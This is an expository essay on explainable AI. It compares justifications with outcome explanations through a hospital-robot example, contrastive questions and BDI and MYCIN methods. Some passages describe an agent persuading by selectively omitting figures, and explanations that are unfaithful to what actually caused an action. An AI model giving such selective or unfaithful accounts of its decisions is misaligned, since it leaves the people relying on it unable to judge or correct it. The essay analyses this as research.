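# Explaining an agent's action by what the alternatives would have led to, or by the goals and rules behind it

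## What the two kinds of explanation say

Artificial agents are programs and machines that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, such as route planners, robots, game-playing systems that learn from rewards, and language models that use software tools. People sometimes want to know why an agent acted as it did, and the field of explainable AI develops ways to tell them. Explanations in this field often take one of two forms, giving either the agent's reasons for its action or the consequences a different action would have had.

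Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine to a ward. The short corridor takes three minutes, but its floor is wet, and the robot estimates a 10% chance of slipping there. The long corridor takes seven minutes, with a 1% chance of slipping. The robot treats a slip as equivalent to 50 minutes of delay, so it scores each route by adding 50 times the chance of slipping to the travel time in minutes. A lower score is better. The short route scores 3 + 0.10 × 50 = 8 and the long one 7 + 0.01 × 50 = 7.5. The robot takes the long corridor, and a nurse waiting for the medicine asks why.

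A justification supports a chosen action by citing the agent's goals, beliefs, preferences or rules. For example, the robot could reply that its goal is to deliver the medicine safely and that it believes the floor of the short corridor is wet. An outcome explanation sets out what would follow from an alternative action, usually beside what follows from the chosen one. The robot could reply that the short corridor would have taken three minutes with a 10% chance of slipping, while the long one takes seven minutes with a 1% chance.

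Both replies are true, but they leave out different things. The justification has no numbers, so the nurse cannot tell whether the danger was large or the delay small. The outcome explanation doesn't state a goal, so she has to work out for herself why the robot accepted a four-minute delay to avoid nine percentage points of risk. Neither reply gives the weight of 50, on which the choice depends. At that weight, avoiding the nine points is worth a delay of up to 4.5 minutes, so the robot accepts four. A fuller justification could include the weight, since it is also a preference.

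### Outcomes for agents that learn

The hospital robot has a formula that anyone can read. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, usually has no such formula. It has a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, and often a set of Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy, with distant rewards typically counting for less. If the hospital robot's reward were its cost with a minus sign, the two corridors would have Q-values of −8 and −7.5. A nurse could use these figures to rank the corridors but would learn nothing from them about minutes or falls.

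For that she needs a rollout, a simulation of what happens after a given action. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, built a display that uses rollouts for a simulated car on a highway. Their program makes the car take an action it did not choose, returns control to the car's policy for a few more steps, and shows the resulting path next to the one the car really took. They describe the display as answering "what if?", in contrast to methods that answer "why?" by presenting the agent's motivation. When chance affects the outcome, a single rollout can mislead. One rollout of the wet corridor would most likely show the robot arriving early and upright, because only about one in ten ends in a fall. Estimating that 10% takes many rollouts or a model of the floor.

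Reward decomposition is a display that splits a Q-value into one part for each thing the agent is rewarded for. It does not fit neatly under either definition. For the short corridor it would show −3 for time and −5 for slipping, and for the long one −7 and −0.5. Amitai and colleagues count it among the "why?" methods because it presents the rewards the agent expects, not the events themselves. But it also contains a forecast about an action the agent never took, so it is probably best to treat it as a hybrid.

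### Contrastive questions and their foils

The nurse expected the robot to take the short corridor, so her real question was why it took the long one instead. A question of the form "why did you do X instead of Y?" is called contrastive. The philosopher Peter Lipton called X, which happened, the fact, and Y, which did not, the foil. For an agent's choice, the foil is the alternative action that the questioner compares with the chosen one. Miller adopts these terms in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), his survey of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers. He reports that most authors on the subject take every why-question to be contrastive, even when the speaker leaves the foil unspoken. But Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he also cites, hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind.

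The foil determines which answers are good. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was to leave the door closed, but a poor one if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Similarly, the wet floor explains why the robot did not take the short corridor, but it would not explain to a nurse who had expected a porter why the robot brought the medicine instead.

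The foil does not determine which kind of explanation the agent gives. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, answers contrastive questions with justifications. A BDI agent is programmed with explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). In Winikoff's example, an agent on its way to get coffee picks up its own staff card instead of a colleague's. It explains the choice by one belief, that its own card was available, and one preference, for its own card over the colleague's. An algorithm has filtered out the reasons that are irrelevant to the contrast.

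In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) answer the same form of question by describing outcomes. Their agent crosses a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user can ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. Their method simulates both routes and builds the answer from the consequences that only one of them has.

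A counterfactual question differs from a contrastive one, though the two are easy to confuse. Winikoff explains in a footnote that a contrastive question asks "why?" about something the agent did, with a possible alternative for reference, whereas a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something the agent did not do. In another paper, *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, he distinguishes them by what the questioner already has. Someone who asks a counterfactual question supplies a difference and wants to know the outcome, while someone who asks a contrastive question supplies the outcome, perhaps with the alternative, and wants to know the difference that accounts for it.

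"What would happen if you took the short corridor?" is therefore a counterfactual question, and an outcome explanation answers it directly. The same figures only indirectly answer "why the long corridor instead of the short one?" Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that their highway display also doesn't explicitly answer the "why" question, but lets viewers infer the agent's preferences from its choice. The nurse has to make a similar inference, and she may make it badly if she doesn't know how the hospital weighs falls against delays.

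### Explanations that change the situation

Authors use the word "counterfactual" for several different things. Amitai and colleagues apply it to any answer to the question "Why p rather than q?". Miller uses it only for the case in which a cause is absent, and calls the outcome that someone expected the "foil". In the hospital example, the counterfactual would be a dry floor and the foil would be a trip down the short corridor. In *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024), a counterfactual explanation identifies the past events that would have brought the foil about. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) adds that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are distinct when a system sorts things into several classes, but that the distinction blurs when there are only two. With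 only two classes, any change that would turn the system away from one would also turn it towards the other.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) define a counterfactual state explanation as a situation that differs as little as possible from the actual one but in which the agent's policy picks a different action. Their agents play Atari video games, and a neural network generates the altered screen. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but when one enemy is removed from the picture, it moves right.

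If everything except *p*, the chance of slipping in the short corridor, stays fixed, the short route is better for the hospital robot when 3 + 50*p* is less than 7.5, that is, when *p* is below 0.09. So the robot could tell the nurse that it would have taken the short corridor if the chance of slipping there had been under 9%.

That is useful to know, partly because it shows how close the decision was. But it is not an outcome explanation, because it changes the floor and lets the robot choose again. An outcome explanation would leave the floor wet and describe what would have happened if the robot had entered the corridor anyway. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and leave explaining the long-term effects of following a policy to future work.

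### Content and purpose

The content of an explanation is separate from its purpose, so an outcome explanation can be used to persuade as well as to inform. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, define justification by its purpose, which is to convince or influence a human teammate when the robot's advice goes against their expectations. Some of the messages they use for this compare the predicted results of two paths, which makes those messages outcome explanations by content. Van der Waa and colleagues likewise note that expected consequences, together with whether the agent finds them good or bad, can serve as an argument for its behaviour.

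The hospital robot could do this without saying anything false, by mentioning the 10% and the 1% and leaving out the three minutes and the seven. Miller observes that if an explanation is meant to make a person trust the agent, persuading them that the decision was correct could matter more than giving its true cause, and that the explainer's goal then differs from that of the listener, who wants to understand.

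Some explanations also combine the content of both kinds. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), a person asks a shopping robot why it did not leave the store while holding everything. The robot replies that it could have done so, but that this would have broken more important rules. When questioned further, it names one of them, the rule against taking an item out of the store without buying it. Like an outcome explanation, the reply describes what the alternative action would have led to, but the consequence it gives is a broken rule.

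Either kind of explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what in fact produced the action. Suppose the hospital robot had no cost formula and only obeyed a rule against wet floors. Its figures for the two corridors might still be accurate, but they would have played no part in the choice. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, defines a justification as explaining why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the agent reached it.

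### Langley's explainable and normative agency

In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019), the computer scientist Pat Langley argues that an agent's explanations must give genuine insight into why it acted. He does not accept plausible rationalisations after the fact from an agent whose decision procedure nobody can interpret, and he thinks opaque policies learned from large training sets fail this standard. The standard is demanding, and it rules out many of the agents whose behaviour people most want explained.

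*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to set out what an agent should be able to explain. It used "explainable agency" for an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Such an agent would state the alternatives it had considered, its reasons for choosing among them, and the results it expected from each. The reasons would make a justification and the expected results an outcome explanation, so the requirement covers both kinds. The paper points to partial precedents in simulated military agents from 1994 and 2004, which recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and handled counterfactual queries.

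In the 2019 paper Langley adds two terms. An agent has normative agency if it follows its society's norms (laws, customs or moral principles) as far as possible. It has justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. His example is a driver who runs red lights and mounts the pavement to rush a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, then explains that a life in danger took priority over traffic law. Langley proposes, as a hypothesis to test experimentally, that any system with explainable and normative agency will have justified agency without extra machinery.

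His terms do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of explanation. Explainable agency covers both. Justified agency is narrower than justification, because a justification may cite a private goal or a belief, as the robot's remark about the wet floor does. That remark would count as justified agency only if it appealed to a norm, such as a hospital rule that robots keep off wet floors.

### Trust, compliance and appropriate reliance

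Researchers who test explanations on people often ask whether trust went up, but "trust" can mean several things. It can mean a feeling, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Luebbers and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". Trust can also mean compliance, which is how often people do what the agent recommends, whether or not it is right. The same study measured compliance as the percentage of a participant's moves that matched the system's recommendations. A third meaning is appropriate reliance, which is stricter than compliance because it requires people to follow the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

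Suppose the robot picks the better corridor on eighty of a hundred deliveries, and the nurse has a button that switches it to the other corridor. A nurse who never presses the button has a compliance of 100%, and twenty deliveries go by the worse corridor. A nurse who presses it only for those twenty has a compliance of 80%, and every delivery goes by the better corridor. A third nurse, who presses it twenty times when the robot was right, also has a compliance of 80%, but only sixty of her deliveries go by the better corridor. All three might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire.

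An explanation that moved the second nurse to 100% compliance would therefore do harm, even if it made her like the robot more. If the robot were always right, compliance would be the same as appropriate reliance, but the less often it is right, the worse compliance is as a measure of good judgement. Alongside ratings of clarity and trust, Langley and colleagues suggested measuring how well people can predict an agent's behaviour in future situations after questioning it. A nurse could predict the robot's behaviour well without trusting it or following its advice.

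## Which mistakes each kind can expose in principle

An explanation can expose a mistake only if the listener can compare it with something she knows or can find out. The hospital robot scored the short corridor at 8 and the long one at 7.5. In its justification it cited safety and the wet floor, and in its outcome explanation it gave the time and risk for each route. Suppose the robot gives these same replies despite an internal fault. The kind of fault then determines what an attentive nurse could notice.

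### Five faults

The robot may be acting on a false belief. Suppose it believes the floor of the short corridor is wet, but a cleaner has dried it. The chance of slipping there is then 1%, and the route's expected cost is 3 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.5. A nurse who has just walked down the corridor will notice the error as soon as she hears the justification. The outcome explanation contains the same error in its 10% chance of slipping, but few people know how often robots slip on dry floors. Watching the robot use the short corridor would reveal the error only slowly. If the chance of slipping were 10%, the probability of a run of trips without a slip would not fall below 5% until the 29th trip.

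The robot may also have the wrong weight. Suppose the hospital regards a slip as equivalent to 20 minutes of delay, but someone entered 50. With the right weight, the short route comes to 3 + 0.10 × 20 = 5 minutes and the long one to 7 + 0.01 × 20 = 7.2, so the robot should have taken the short one. Both replies are still true, and a nurse who hears the justification will agree that safety matters and that the floor is wet. The outcome explanation also shows her that the robot took four extra minutes to avoid nine percentage points of risk, which are worth only 1.8 minutes at 20 minutes per slip. From this she can work out that the robot must count a slip as more than 4 ÷ 0.09, or about 44, minutes.

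An outcome explanation makes a wrong prediction easier to catch, at least in this case. Suppose slow fire doors make the long route take 12 minutes, which raises its total penalty to 12.5. The nurse could refute the outcome explanation's "seven minutes" with a clock. The justification doesn't mention time, so a nurse given only that would notice that the medicine was late but not know whether the robot had misjudged the delay or accepted it for safety. But the clock helps only because the robot took the long corridor. The trip would not have revealed an error about the short one. Outcome explanations are useful because they describe actions the agent didn't take, but events are least likely to test those descriptions.

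Suppose that a lift would have cost 4, but that the robot never considered it. Both replies are true and neither mentions a lift. A nurse who knows about the lift can ask why the robot didn't use it, and any honest answer will reveal the omission. Otherwise, neither kind of explanation will reveal it unless the robot also lists the options it considered and the nurse shows the list to someone with a floor plan. Such omissions are normal in larger problems. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, studied an agent for a strategy game that can offer tens of thousands of actions at one decision. The agent looks ahead from only 20 of them, which it selects with a learned ranking.

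Finally, the explanation may be unfaithful to how the robot chose. Suppose a technician marked the short corridor as closed on the robot's map last year and forgot to remove the mark, while a separate program writes the explanations from sensor data. The floor really is wet and every figure is right, so today's choice happens to be correct. On a dry day, the robot would still take the long corridor at a cost of 7.5, when the short one would cost 3.5. The justification gives a false reason for the robot's action, but the nurse can't detect this by looking at the floor. She would have to see what the robot does when the floor is dry. The outcome explanation doesn't state why the robot acted, although she may well infer a reason from it.

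| Fault | True cost, short and long | What the justification exposes | What the outcome explanation exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief (the floor is dry) | 3.5 and 7.5 | The error, to anyone who has seen the floor | A 10% risk that looks too high, to someone who knows the usual rate |
| Wrong weight (20, not 50) | 5 and 7.2 | Nothing, unless it includes the weight | A poor trade-off, to someone with her own view of falls and delays |
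| Wrong prediction (the long route takes 12 minutes) | 8 and 12.5 | Nothing, unless it includes the expected time | The error, to anyone with a clock, because the robot took that route |
| Missed option (a lift that costs 4) | 8 and 7.5 | Nothing, unless the user asks about the lift | Nothing, unless the user asks about the lift |
| Unfaithful report (the corridor is closed on the map) | 8 and 7.5 | Nothing, without a trial on a dry floor | Nothing, without a trial on a dry floor |

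Much of the difference between the two columns comes from what each reply leaves out. A justification that gave every belief, weight and expected time would expose the first three faults. But it would also include every figure in the outcome explanation, and few nurses would have time to listen to it.

### Letting the user judge the options

The wrong weight is the best argument for outcome explanations, since the nurse can notice it without knowing anything about the robot's formula. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) takes this idea further by imagining two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always says what the right answer is and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, offers evidence for and against it, does the same for any other option you raise, and never gives an answer. Miller thinks current decision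 tools resemble Bluster and that designers should build tools like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

His criticism applies to many outcome explanations as well as to justifications. He calls a contrastive explanation "persuasive" because it supplies evidence for the recommended option and against the others. It also compares each alternative only with the recommendation, so if the robot recommends the long corridor, the nurse can't use its explanations to compare the short corridor with the lift.

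Under Miller's proposal, the robot would list the three minutes in favour of the short corridor and the 10% risk against it, then the 1% risk in favour of the long corridor and the seven minutes against it. If the nurse suggested the lift, the robot would do the same for it. This would deal with the wrong weight, because she would apply her own, and she could add a missed option. It would do little about a false belief or a wrong prediction, because the evidence would come from the same sensors and map.

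There is some evidence that the approach helps people decide. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who decided best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system that shows positive and negative evidence for each hypothesis. People made more accurate decisions with it, and relied on the machine less, than when they received a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely than people with a recommendation to disregard the machine when it was right. Miller also reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence, because he also describes experiments in which participants most disliked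 the methods that best reduced over-reliance.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are fairly important and come up rarely, and doubts that it will reduce anyone's mental load. It is therefore poorly suited to choosing a corridor for each of a hundred deliveries, and much better suited to setting the weight on slipping, which the hospital does once. But even there, the managers could not learn from the evidence that the right figure is 20. In Miller's own comparison of five approaches to decision support, none, including his, helps to determine what the people affected value.

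A defender of justifications can reply that users' judgements may be worse than the agent's. A nurse in a hurry might consider a slip no worse than a five-minute delay because she doesn't pay for repairs or clean up the spilled medicine. She would then conclude that the robot made a mistake, when it had followed a sensible hospital policy. She would need to hear about the policy to see that the robot's choice was sensible.

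### The agent's own forecast or an independent one

How much an outcome explanation can expose also depends on where its predictions come from. If the robot explains its choice using the same map it used to choose, the explanation repeats any fault in the map. The robot expected seven minutes when it chose, so it gives the nurse the same figure when she asks. An independent simulator with correct data about the fire doors would predict 12 minutes, and the nurse would see straight away that the long corridor was a bad choice.

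But the robot never expected 12 minutes, so that figure doesn't explain why it went that way. If the nurse thinks it did, she will wrongly conclude that the robot knowingly took nine extra minutes to avoid nine points of risk, which would make sense only if it counted a slip as more than 100 minutes. She may then ask an engineer to lower the weight it gives to slips, which was already correct.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, found a real case of this in blackjack, where a player who takes too many cards goes over 21 and loses. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past experience. The badly trained agent stopped taking cards early because its learned estimate of how often it would go over 21 was higher than the well-trained agent's. A simulation of its play shows that it stops early but doesn't show the exaggerated estimate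 that causes this. Yau and colleagues list several reasons why a simulation can differ from an agent's learned expectations, including chance, differences between the training environment and the later one, and systematic biases in the learning method.

An agent's expectations can be hard to recover because a Q-value is a single number, and different futures can produce the same one. For the hospital robot, a cost of 7.5 could mean either seven minutes with a 1% chance of slipping or 2.5 minutes with a 10% chance. Yau and colleagues prove a version of this point with an agent choosing between two branches. On either branch the best final move earns 2 and the other earns 1, so both opening moves have a Q-value of 2, and that value doesn't show which branch the agent expects to follow.

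Their solution is to record the expectations during training. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, it uses a matching rule to update a table, H, of the situations it expects to reach. For an action *a* in situation *s*, the table holds the expected number of times that the agent will later be in each situation *s′* and take each action *a′*, with distant visits counting for less where the agent discounts distant rewards. If R is the reward for each of those steps, then

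Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ H(*s*, *a*; *s′*, *a′*) × R(*s′*, *a′*),

where the sum runs over every *s′* and *a′*. The equation guarantees that the reported expectations add up to the value on which the agent acts. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table and start with every entry at zero. It doesn't cover agents that use neural networks, and Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong attribution of intent could lead people to hold the wrong party accountable after an accident.

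A forecast from the agent's own faulty model can expose the fault if the forecast is impossible as well as wrong. Lam and colleagues describe how five developers and designers of the strategy-game agent spent about four hours looking through its forecasts, mostly at suspicious moments in games it had lost. In one forecast, a badly damaged base regained health, although the rules of the game make damage permanent. In another case, two forecasts differed in the number of soldiers in the lower lane, although both players had spent their money in the upper lane. The study shows that experts can find such errors in their own system, but not that most users would. In the hospital, a nurse who knew that the long corridor was 180 metres long and that the robot's top speed was 0.25 metres per second would know that it couldn't get through in seven minutes. She couldn't catch a mistaken forecast of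 a 10% risk on a dry floor in the same way, because a risk of that size is physically possible.

It is probably best to show both the agent's forecast and the simulator's, clearly labeled. The agent's forecast is the one that helps explain why it acted, and a difference between the two points to an error in either the agent's model or the simulator.

### Rules and responsibility

Some mistakes don't show in the outcome. Suppose a hospital rule bars robots from the long corridor at night because patients sleep beside it. The robot uses the corridor one night, nobody wakes up, and the medicine arrives after seven minutes. The times and risks in the outcome explanation don't reveal the mistake. If the robot instead listed the rules it had applied, the nurse could see that this one was missing.

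A forecast can show that an action breaks a rule if the designers count the breach as an outcome. Langley points out that designers can encode a norm either as a rule about actions or as a value attached to the states that actions lead to. With the second method, "breaks the night rule" would appear next to the seven minutes. But the forecast can't reveal the breach of a rule that is missing from the model. The method can also distort what a rule means, because once a breach is measured in minutes, a large enough saving of time will justify it. Some philosophers think that certain moral reasons don't work like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes the view that some considerations, for example that an act would take an innocent life, "silence" competing reasons instead of outweighing them.

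The argument from responsibility depends on the distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. In philosophy, a motivating reason is one for which somebody acts, and a normative reason is one that counts in favour of the action. The encyclopedia's example is a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity then justifies the tax but doesn't explain why she introduced it. The case of the robot with the forgotten mark on its map is similar, since the wet floor supports the robot's choice but did not cause it.

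A false belief can explain an action without giving a good reason for it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so his belief explains the murder, but the infidelity he takes as his reason doesn't exist. Similarly, the robot's belief that the floor is wet explains the long trip even when the floor is dry, but a dry floor gives it no reason to make one. What researchers on artificial agents call a justification usually presents the agent's goals and beliefs both as what moved it and as what supports its choice, without separating the two. A careful nurse would ask whether those really were the robot's reasons, and then whether they were good ones.

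Responsibility often depends on the reasons that moved the agent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) takes a definition of intention from the legal philosopher Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A description of the result alone doesn't establish any of these. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* discusses a host who gives his guests a poisoned cake. If he didn't know about the poison, and his ignorance wasn't his fault, he did the wrong thing but has an excuse, even though the guests suffer the same harm as if he had known.

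Suppose the robot enters the wet corridor, slips and injures a patient. If it believed the floor was dry, the hospital should look at the sensors and the people who maintain them. If it knew the floor was wet but gave too little weight to the risk of slipping, the hospital should talk to whoever set that weight. The accident is the same in both cases, so an account of its consequences can't show who is responsible.

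Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply to this argument, though not in defence of outcome explanations. They think people affected by an automated decision have a right to normative reasons, and that searching for motivating reasons inside opaque systems will usually fail. Their model is an American appeals court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to discover what really moved her. They accept extreme exceptions, such as evidence that she took a bribe.

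Babic and colleagues also imagine a program that ranks 100 patients waiting for organs. It puts 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of 50 black patients in their twenties and in good health. Explaining how the program works would not make this ranking acceptable. To defend it, somebody would have to give a moral argument about the process, the distribution of outcomes, or both. Babic and colleagues hold that people, not the program, must make that argument, and that the people responsible for the decision are to blame if it turns out to be unjustified.

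This is a persuasive account of what a patient can demand, but it is less helpful to someone who has to repair the system. On a wet day, the robot with the forgotten mark would pass their test, because there are good reasons to take the long corridor. A review of many trips would eventually show the needless detours on dry days, but someone would still need to know what actually determines the robot's route to find the mark and delete it.

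The remaining advantage of justifications is that beliefs about things the nurse can see are quick to check. She can check "the floor is wet" with one look, while she might need dozens of trips to check a 10% risk. But she can't test the belief that "the long corridor takes seven minutes" until the robot has made the journey. The robot may also cite only the beliefs that favour its choice, which is Miller's objection to Bluster.

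Some agents have no explicit beliefs to cite. A model-free agent learns which actions earn rewards without learning a model of what the actions do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that such an agent could still meet Duff's definition, because training has made it more likely to pick actions that lead to the rewarded result, and this might count as believing that those actions lead to it. The paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far. If a hospital robot of this type said that it believed the floor was wet, someone would have had to build a way of turning its learned habits into that sentence. The nurse could check whether the floor was wet, but that would not show whether the robot believed it.

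## How agents produce justifications from goals, beliefs and rules

Justifications are easiest to produce when the agent's program already contains goals, beliefs and rules in a form people can read. Engineers began to build explanations from such programs in the 1970s, and the first explanations were little more than printouts of the rules.

### From reciting rules to supporting them

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. It advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the code for the rule behind the program's current question. The team realised that doctors could use this display too if it were in English. Randall Davis later renamed the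 command WHY and added another, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts it has established, including the organism's rod shape, and then the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN gives the next goal up, which is to identify the organism. HOW goes in the other direction, to the basis for a fact. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the gram stain result, one of the three facts, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

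MYCIN could answer WHY and HOW questions because it kept a history tree while it ran. Each node held a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded. MYCIN moved up the tree to answer a WHY question and down it to answer a HOW question. The rules were fairly easy to turn into English because they were all built from 60 standard components, each with its own template.

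These replies are justifications because they cite the program's goals, beliefs and rules, but they don't support the rules themselves. MYCIN could not explain to a doctor why an infection caught outside hospital points to that family of bacteria. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls the missing material "support knowledge" and reports that its absence mattered most in teaching, where students did not already know the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules condense underlying models of disease, and that only those models can support them.

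Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, tried to supply this support. He compared an expert system to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was the Digitalis Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. When a doctor asked the old version why it was requesting the blood calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The reply didn't explain what calcium had to do with digitalis.

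When asked why it needed the potassium level, the new version gave a medical reason: low potassium and digitalis both increase "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm, so the program reduces the digitalis dose when potassium is low.

The old program could not give this explanation because its programmers had used medical knowledge to write the code but had not included that knowledge in it. Swartout therefore had another program, the Writer, write the advisor and record its reasoning. The Writer had a model of the medical facts, such as what low potassium causes, and general principles about what to do. One principle was that if a finding, together with a higher dose of a drug, can cause a dangerous change in the patient, the advisor should check for that finding and reduce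 the dose if it is present. The Writer searched the medical facts for findings that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a step for each. It saved both matches, and the explanation routines looked them up when a doctor asked why.

Swartout reserves "justification" for answers of this second sort, which show that an action is reasonable by the principles of the field. By his definition, MYCIN's replies only describe what the program was doing. His own system's answer is also close to an outcome explanation, since it describes what a full dose might do to a patient with low potassium. This overlap is hard to avoid in medicine, where the usual reason for a treatment rule is what happens to patients without it.

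The hospital robot could cite only a rule against wet floors, as MYCIN would, or it could also explain that its wheels slip on water and that a fall could spill the medicine. The second reply would help a nurse who knows nothing about robots. But someone would have to set out the facts and principles before the robot's program existed, and Swartout had to rebuild large parts of the Digitalis Advisor to get his explanations.

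### Reading reasons off a goal-plan tree

BDI agents don't need rebuilding in this way, because their programs already contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans. People explain their choices of action by citing desires, beliefs and valuings (preferences between options), and a BDI program has something corresponding to each. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues used this similarity to answer questions of the form "why did you do X?". Winikoff later extended the method to contrastive questions.

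The method works on a goal-plan tree, which sets out the ways in which an agent can pursue a goal. The tips of the tree are actions. Each action can have preconditions, which must hold before the agent can do it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Every other node is a goal, and its children are smaller goals or actions. Some goals require all their children, in a fixed order or in any order. Others require only one, so the agent has to choose, and a condition attached to a child determines whether that option is open. The tree for Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent looks like this:

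- Get coffee (one of the following)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (all of the following, in order)
    - Get a staff card (one of the following)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (go there, take a coffee pod, get the coffee)
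  - Get shop coffee, if the agent has money (go there, pay, get the coffee)

Suppose both cards are available and the agent has money, but Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

To find the desires, the method goes up the tree from the action to the top and collects the goals on the way. It skips any goal that requires only one of its children, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee". In this example, the only desire left is for kitchen coffee.

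The beliefs come from three places. The first is the preconditions of the action and of all earlier actions, except those the agent's own earlier steps brought about. An agent that buys coffee at the shop would not cite being at the shop, because it went there to buy the coffee. The second is the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it. The third is the conditions that failed for options the agent did not take. In the example, these are the beliefs that the agent has its own card, that a staff card is available, and that Ann is not in her office.

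Valuings come from options the agent had but did not choose. The agent could have taken a colleague's card or gone to the shop, so the method records that the agent prefers its own card to a colleague's and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The full answer has six factors: one desire, three beliefs and two valuings.

Now suppose the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Both actions are ways to get a staff card, so they share every goal above them in the tree. A shared goal can't explain why the agent chose one action over the other, so the method removes the desire for kitchen coffee and the belief that a staff card is available. It also removes Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, which belong to a choice higher up the tree. It keeps only the factors from the lowest shared goal, where the agent chose between the two actions.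 This leaves two of the six factors, the belief that the agent has its own card and the preference for using it.

How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the question were "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two actions would share only the goal at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's definition would remove nothing. The answer would still include Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to a choice between the kitchen and the shop, and the preference between the two cards. When the questioner doesn't name a foil, the method finds every action that could have replaced the chosen one and combines the answers. In the coffee example, this again gives all six factors.

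The filter drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a person who asks about this action found nothing odd in what came before. That is reasonable in most conversations, but if the agent went wrong several steps earlier and the person has only now noticed, the contrastive answer may omit the belief that caused the mistake.

To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and two to five children for every goal. He took these proportions from a published tree with 22 nodes. For each action in each tree, his program simulated a run containing that action and compared the size of the full answer with that of the contrastive answer for every valid foil. As full answers grew beyond ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same size. This makes sense because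 a full answer can gain a factor from every earlier action that has a precondition, whereas a contrastive answer leaves those actions out. Winikoff also found substantial reductions in two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics system.

The test is good evidence that the answers stay short, but it can't show that they keep the right factors, because the conditions in a random tree have no meaning and no real person is asking the questions. Winikoff also tested both kinds of answer with people, and they did not consistently prefer the shorter one.

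### What the agent has to record

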